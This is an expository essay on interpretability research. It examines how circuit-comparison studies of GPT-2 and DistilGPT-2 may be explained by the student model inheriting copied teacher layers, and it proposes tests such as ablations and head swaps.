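Disputes like this are easier to settle when researchers know the circuit in advance. *InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, is a set of transformers whose circuits are known. They start from a short program and train a network with interchange interventions until its components behave like the program's variables. They also train the remaining components to have no effect on the output. The network's weights are still learned by gradient descent, as in an ordinary network.

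Sun and Toneva used the same technique to test a method for comparing networks. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each program they made 100 transformers with different architectures and weights, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

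The congruity method doesn't require anyone to state the algorithm. For each network, it uses variants that should have the same algorithm, made for example by altering components outside the circuit. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for a linear map. Congruity is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, since the comparison then doesn't distinguish the networks.

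Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore partly reflects the level of description, since two sorting programs are the same algorithm when described broadly but different algorithms when described in detail.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, where earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, which could make their activations differ even if the circuits were the same. The synthetic networks are better evidence because those with the same program had different architectures.

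The same test bed could evaluate head mappings. If two networks implement the same program, the program specifies which components should be partners, so researchers could count how many pairs an ablation-based mapping gets right. They could also check whether it matches components of a sorting network to those of a counting network. A mapping that fails on such networks is unlikely to work on GPT-2, but one that succeeds might not work there either, because components trained to follow a short program may lack the backups that make GPT-2's heads hard to test one at a time.

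## What the measures report on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Researchers have applied many of the measures to the same pair of networks, GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2, although neither has a known program to check a comparison against. *What Survives Distillation?* compared the two networks by CKA, attention patterns, direct logit attribution and activation patching. Haskins and Adams traced the circuits for number sequences and ablated their parts. Both sets of results depend on how DistilGPT-2 was initialised, which neither paper fully takes into account. Below, L9H1 means head 1 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

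### The layers DistilGPT-2 started from

Hugging Face's *Distil* code (2019) contains a script that builds a starting point for a student. Its header describes it as specific to two pairs, one of which is GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The script copies the teacher's embeddings, its final normalisation and six complete layers:

| Student layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from GPT-2 layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

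The heads within a layer keep their order, so the student's L4H1 starts with the weights of GPT-2's L9H1.

The script alone does not prove that Hugging Face made the released model this way. A reply in abhilashpal's forum thread *Training DistilGPT2* suggests a training command that loads no starting weights. But the sample commands for DistilBERT in *Distil* don't load any either, even though DistilBERT started from BERT's layers. The forum command also freezes the position embeddings, which would make little sense if they were random. *What Survives Distillation?* describes the student as initialised from every other teacher layer, which is roughly the same scheme. The matched heads below are better evidence for the exact list. Comparing the two models' published weights head by head would check it directly.

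In *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) copied the same six GPT-2 layers into a six-layer model and trained it without a teacher, as an ordinary language model, on half of a large web corpus. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 46.91 on Wikipedia text, against 45.26 for DistilGPT-2. A model like this would be a useful control, because any circuit it shares with DistilGPT-2 could come from the copied weights and ordinary training alone.

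### Whole layers under two pairings

*What Survives Distillation?* ran both networks on 1,000 short stories and compared layers with the same number, then layers at the same relative depth. The paper's formula for relative depth pairs student layers 3 and 4 with teacher layers 6 and 8. However, its list of pairs for CKA uses teacher layers 7 and 9 instead, and is the same as the list of copied layers.

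| Measure | Same layer number | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, early layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CKA, middle layers | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| CKA, last student layer | 0.314 | 0.790 |
| Cosine of activations, last student layer | 0.385 | 0.969 |
| Cosine of attention patterns, heads with the same number | 0.631 | 0.894 |
| Correlation of sparse-autoencoder features, last student layer | 0.086 | 0.529 |

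Because CKA rises from 0.314 to 0.790, the paper concludes that the student compresses the teacher's processing into fewer steps instead of cutting it short. A simpler explanation is that student layer 5 began as a copy of teacher layer 11. Both are also the last layer before the output, where distillation trains the student to match the teacher. Teacher layer 5 has neither connection to student layer 5.

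The cosine of 0.969 would be remarkable for separately trained networks. If their coordinates were unrelated, the cosine between two activation vectors of width 768 would typically have a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.04$. Here, the copied embeddings give both streams the same coordinates from the start. The forum command also includes DistilBERT's loss term for aligning internal vectors, which may have raised the cosine.

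Attention patterns give more direct evidence about heads. In paired layers, the patterns of heads with the same number have an average cosine of 0.894, even though head numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks. The causal mask and attention to the first token raise this figure, so it should be compared with the cosine between heads with different numbers in the same two layers, but that control is missing.

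The features come from a sparse autoencoder trained only on GPT-2, so this measure misses features that only the student has, as the paper acknowledges. For the student's first layer, the paper used a third pairing, with teacher layer 1, and the features hardly correlated (0.0002). The pairing seems a likelier cause than the real divergence the paper suggests. When the same student layer is paired with teacher layer 0, its source, the feature correlation is 0.339, and the cosine between activations rises from 0.184 to 0.989.

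One measure suggests that the copied layers changed. The logit lens applies the network's final output map to an intermediate layer and checks how often the top-scoring token is correct. Student layer 1 was correct 2.10 times as often as teacher layer 2, but the gain was only 0.039, which implies accuracies of roughly 7.5 and 3.5 per cent. Student layer 4 was more accurate than teacher layer 8 by 0.068. The student's layers have fewer layers after them and evidently adapted to produce usable predictions sooner.

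### The number-sequence circuit

Haskins and Adams used prompts in which four rising numbers appear among filler words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." When they ablated everything outside the circuit they had found, the logit difference fell by only 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 20 per cent in DistilGPT-2. They then matched heads with similar attention patterns and compared the effects of ablating each one. The table also converts their percentages into logits, using average logit differences of 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

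| Role | GPT-2 head | Change | Logits lost | Student head | Change | Logits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | L4H4 | −33.18% | 2.03 | L2H4 | −87.73% | 3.29 |
| Move them to the last token | L7H11 | −41.64% | 2.55 | L3H11 | −72.83% | 2.73 |
| Produce the next number | L9H1 | −34.94% | 2.14 | L4H1 | −77.57% | 2.91 |

Haskins and Adams infer that the student relies more on single heads because it has fewer backups. The percentages exaggerate the difference because the student's logit difference is smaller to begin with. The two heads that move the numbers matter almost equally when measured in logits.

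The average effect over all components supports the inference better. Ablating one component lowers performance by an average of 3.06 per cent in GPT-2 and 12.24 per cent in DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 has half as many components, so the average would double if the total effect stayed the same, but it is four times as large.

Haskins and Adams also tested the heads' roles with activation patching, changing only the part of each head that determines what it copies. L7H11 recovered 8.3 times as much of the logit difference as the next-best head in its layer, and the same ratio for the student's L3H11 was 6.4. This is good evidence that both heads move the numbers, and it does not depend on comparing their attention patterns.

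The heads that produce the next number differ in which tokens they promote, a difference that their attention patterns would not reveal. Haskins and Adams passed each head's output through the final output map and checked the five highest-scoring tokens. For GPT-2's L9H1, these included the correct next number in 87.37 per cent of prompts and the last number given in 59.27 per cent. For DistilGPT-2's L4H1, the figures were 96.64 and 3.61 per cent.

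GPT-2's successor head, L9H1, also does not work alone. A linear probe recovered the next number from GPT-2's residual stream with 94.3 per cent accuracy at layer 9, but with 75.3 per cent accuracy already at layer 8, before L9H1 acts. Earlier layers must therefore supply much of the answer, or information from which a probe can compute it.

### Matches and their ancestors

The table compares the reported matches with the layers the script copies. The year comparison comes from *What Survives Distillation?*, and the other rows come from Haskins and Adams.

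| Role | GPT-2 head | Matched student head | Student head began as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Moving numbers | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
| Producing the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Comparing years | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Attending to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Induction | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10, another induction head |
| Name mover | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2, another name mover |
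| Detecting duplicate tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |

In the number circuit, all three student heads began as copies of the teacher heads they match. Even given the correct layers, three randomly chosen head numbers would all be right with probability only $1/12^3 = 1/1{,}728$. The matches also support the exact list of copied layers. If the developers had copied layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the student's L4H1 would have started as L8H1 rather than as the head it matches.

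Two of the three matches that don't fit are near misses. For the indirect object task, Haskins and Adams chose one teacher head to represent each role. Their induction head, L5H5, was in a layer that the script skips, and the student head they matched to it started as a different induction head. The student head they matched to the name mover L9H9 also started as a different name mover. They call this second match loose because the student head attends much less to the correct name.

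Skipped layers may also explain what the student lacks. DistilGPT-2 has no counterpart to GPT-2's L1H5, a head that attends to earlier members of the sequence. Ablating this head in GPT-2 reduces the logit difference by 27.83 per cent. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation drops such functions because they are not crucial, and note that DistilBERT also lacks a head that BERT has for attending to repeated tokens (L1H11). In both cases, the script skips layer 1, so the student never received the head. The GPT-2 MLP that harms performance also has no counterpart, and it is in layer 8, which the script skips too.

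Haskins and Adams also report that the student's layer 4 MLP merges the functions of GPT-2's MLPs in layers 9 and 10. Its similarity was 0.634 to the layer 9 MLP and 0.687 to the layer 10 MLP. The student's MLP began as a copy of the layer 9 MLP, and the script skips layer 10, so the slightly higher similarity to layer 10 is consistent with a merger. But if the two teacher MLPs resemble each other, a student MLP that had kept only one function could have similar scores. Measuring how similar the teacher MLPs are to each other would help distinguish these cases, as would predicting the student MLP's output from both teacher MLPs at once.

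BERT fits the inheritance account less well. The code copies the same six layers into DistilBERT, so copies of BERT's layer 4 heads start in the student's layer 2. Yet Haskins and Adams match L4H2 in BERT to L1H9 in the student, and L4H0 to L0H0. Either these functions moved during training or the matches are wrong. Both BERT models do poorly on number sequences, and Haskins and Adams describe their components as noisier and less specialised. Testing the inherited copies, L2H2 and L2H0, would help show which explanation is right.

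An MLP inherited from another model does not necessarily keep the same role. DistilBERT's layer 5 MLP began as BERT's layer 11 MLP, and their activations still have a similarity of 0.928. But on number sequences, ablating BERT's MLP lowers performance by 76.68 per cent, while ablating DistilBERT's lowers it by 4.98 per cent.

### Comparing years: remapped or retained

In the greater-than task, the network must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. According to *What Survives Distillation?*, GPT-2 is 94.0 per cent accurate and DistilGPT-2 87.3 per cent. GPT-2 assigns a total probability of 0.855 to valid years, and DistilGPT-2 assigns 0.750, which is 87.7 per cent of GPT-2's figure.

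Head L9H1 in GPT-2 and head L4H1 in DistilGPT-2 are each among their model's main direct contributors to the answer. Their attention patterns have a mean correlation of 0.945 and a median of 0.981. The paper calls this "active remapping" of a late mechanism into a shallower network.

If L4H1 began as L9H1, the mechanism did not have to move between heads; the layers around it were removed, and training then preserved its attention pattern. Such a high correlation is also less surprising for an inherited pair, because heads with the same number in paired layers had an average cosine of 0.894 on ordinary stories, although this figure comes from a different measure and different text.

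The correlation covers the whole attention pattern, and the task depends mainly on how much the last token attends to the two digits to be exceeded. The paper gives that attention for five prompts:

| Year in the prompt | GPT-2 L9H1 | DistilGPT-2 L4H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1102 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| 1503 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| 1804 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 1505 | 0.085 | 0.233 |
| 1006 | 0.082 | 0.091 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97 with the year 1804 included and at 0.14 without it. Five prompts are too few to show that the heads differ, but this difference shows why the correlation should be computed on the relevant attention over the full set of prompts.

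The paper acknowledges that a matching head does not establish a matching circuit. A complete account would have to use both activation patching and path patching, which intervenes on the connection between two components, to verify the heads that encode the year and then the causal path from them through the comparison to the output. The paper also covers only two circuits in one pair of models and does not ablate L4H1 on the year task. The ablation by Haskins and Adams shows that the head matters for number sequences, which is encouraging but concerns a different task.

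The paper patched the student's early heads L0H1 and L1H5 because GPT-2's heads at those addresses encode the year. Their normalised scores were 0.517 and 0.465, compared with 0.606 and 0.557 in GPT-2. The student's L0H1 began as a copy of GPT-2's L0H1, but its L1H5 began as a copy of GPT-2's L2H5. Either the student rebuilt the function in a head that happens to have the same address, or many early heads would score this well. Patching the other heads in the first two layers would show which is true.

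### The missing name movers

The indirect object task gives the opposite result. *What Survives Distillation?* measured accuracies of 94.8 per cent for GPT-2 and 35.2 per cent for DistilGPT-2, with average logit differences of 2.94 and −0.47. DistilGPT-2 does worse than guessing between the two names, so it tends to rank the repeated one higher. The alignment score of 0.918 for this pair and task does not reflect this poor performance. The paper suggests that DistilGPT-2 may simply favour names it has seen more often, but does not test this.

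The paper describes the failure as a complete collapse of the circuit and explains it by depth. It treats the 19 circuit heads in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11 as absent from a six-layer student. But the script copies three of those layers. Of the 26 heads the paper lists, 15 have copies in the student:

| Role | Copies in DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 heads not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L0H1, L1H2, L2H11 | none |
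| Duplicate token | L0H10 | L3H0 |
| Induction | L3H2, L3H10 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9 |
| S-inhibition | L3H3, L3H9 | L8H6, L8H10 |
| Name mover | L4H6, L4H9, L5H2 | L10H0, L10H6 |
| Negative name mover | L5H10 | L10H7 |
| Backup name mover | L4H0, L4H1, L5H9 | L10H2, L10H10 |

S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

The paper also looked for the early heads in the student at the same layer and head numbers as in GPT-2. Patching seven student heads did little to recover the correct answer. Only two of the seven, both in layer 0, began as copies of the heads it was looking for. For example, it tested the student's L4H11 as a previous-token head, but that head began as a copy of GPT-2's L9H11. The student's L2H11 began as the copy of GPT-2's L4H11, and Haskins and Adams found an almost identical attention pattern there.

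The search for name movers did allow a student head to match a GPT-2 head with a different layer or head index. The paper ranked the student's components by direct logit attribution, kept the top 20, and compared their attention patterns with those of GPT-2's five name movers. It chose matches on 500 prompts and checked them on another 500. The last column shows the student head's preference for the correct name over the repeated one, as a share of the teacher head's preference.

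| GPT-2 name mover | Best match | CKA | Pattern correlation | Preference kept | Inherited copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | L0H1 | 0.459 | −0.15 | 0.0% | L4H6 |
| L9H9 | L0H1 | 0.326 | −0.14 | 0.0% | L4H9 |
| L10H0 | L1H6 | 0.515 | 0.44 | −14.6% | none |
| L10H6 | L1H6 | 0.393 | 0.65 | −21.3% | none |
| L11H2 | L1H6 | 0.178 | 0.78 | undefined | L5H2 |

None of the matched heads acts as a name mover. The highest pattern correlation, 0.78, is for a head in the student's second layer, and the negative percentages mean that L1H6 slightly favors the repeated name. Results on the two prompt sets are very close, so sampling noise does not explain the poor matches. The candidate list is a more likely cause, because the search returned only two student heads, both in the first two layers, and none of the three inherited name movers.

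The inherited heads may never have been on the list. The student's largest contribution from any layer was 0.0168, compared with 2.74 in GPT-2, and every class of circuit head scored approximately zero. If differences that small are mostly noise, the top 20 is close to a random sample of the student's 78 components. The chance that it leaves out all three inherited name movers is then

$$\frac{58\times57\times56}{78\times77\times76}\approx0.41.$$

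These heads are even more likely to be excluded if they now promote the wrong name. The ranking by direct attribution was meant to find components that favour the correct name, so if it accounts for sign, a head that copies the repeated name would rank near the bottom.

The direct contributions should add up to the student's logit difference of −0.47. If no component contributes much in favour of the correct name, either several contribute against it or the attribution method fails to account for part of the difference. A possible explanation is that the inherited name movers still copy names but no longer receive a strong enough signal about which name to avoid. Two of the four S-inhibition heads and three of the five induction heads were in skipped layers. Without that signal, a name mover could favour the repeated name simply because it occurs twice.

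This is a hypothesis that a researcher could easily test by measuring where the student's L4H6, L4H9 and L5H2 attend from the last token, checking which names they copy, and ablating all three together. If they promote the repeated name, ablating them should bring the logit difference closer to zero. If they no longer copy names, the paper's description of a collapse applies to them too. The paper allows that the student might use another mechanism and recommends an automated search for it.

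### Swapping heads

*How Does Model Distillation Impact Circuits?* (Ranawat, 2024) tried a more direct comparison on a small scale. On a pronoun-resolution task, it paired heads from the two models and swapped them. One pair was GPT-2's L11H8 and L5H8, the copy that DistilGPT-2 inherited.

Putting GPT-2's heads into the student raised the average logit difference by 68 per cent but lowered accuracy by 7.7 per cent. This can happen if the swap increases the difference on sentences the student already gets right but makes it get a few close ones wrong. Putting the student's heads into GPT-2 did no significant harm. Ranawat concludes that distillation largely preserves the circuit.

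The swap may have been harmless because GPT-2 doesn't need those heads or has backups for them, which makes it weaker evidence that the paired heads are interchangeable. Ablating the same heads would show how much harm a bad replacement could do. The accuracy loss in the other direction is also evidence against interchangeability. Swapping in a different GPT-2 head from the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to the pair.

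Inherited weights also allow swaps of larger units. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine existing models into models of intermediate size without further training.

A swap could also test the explanation for the missing name movers. On indirect object sentences, a researcher could give the student's L4H9 the attention pattern of GPT-2's L9H9 and leave the rest of the student unchanged. If the student then favours the correct name, its inherited head can still copy names but was attending to the wrong one. If nothing changes, either the head can no longer copy names or later layers no longer use its output. Direct logit attribution on the patched run would distinguish between these two cases.
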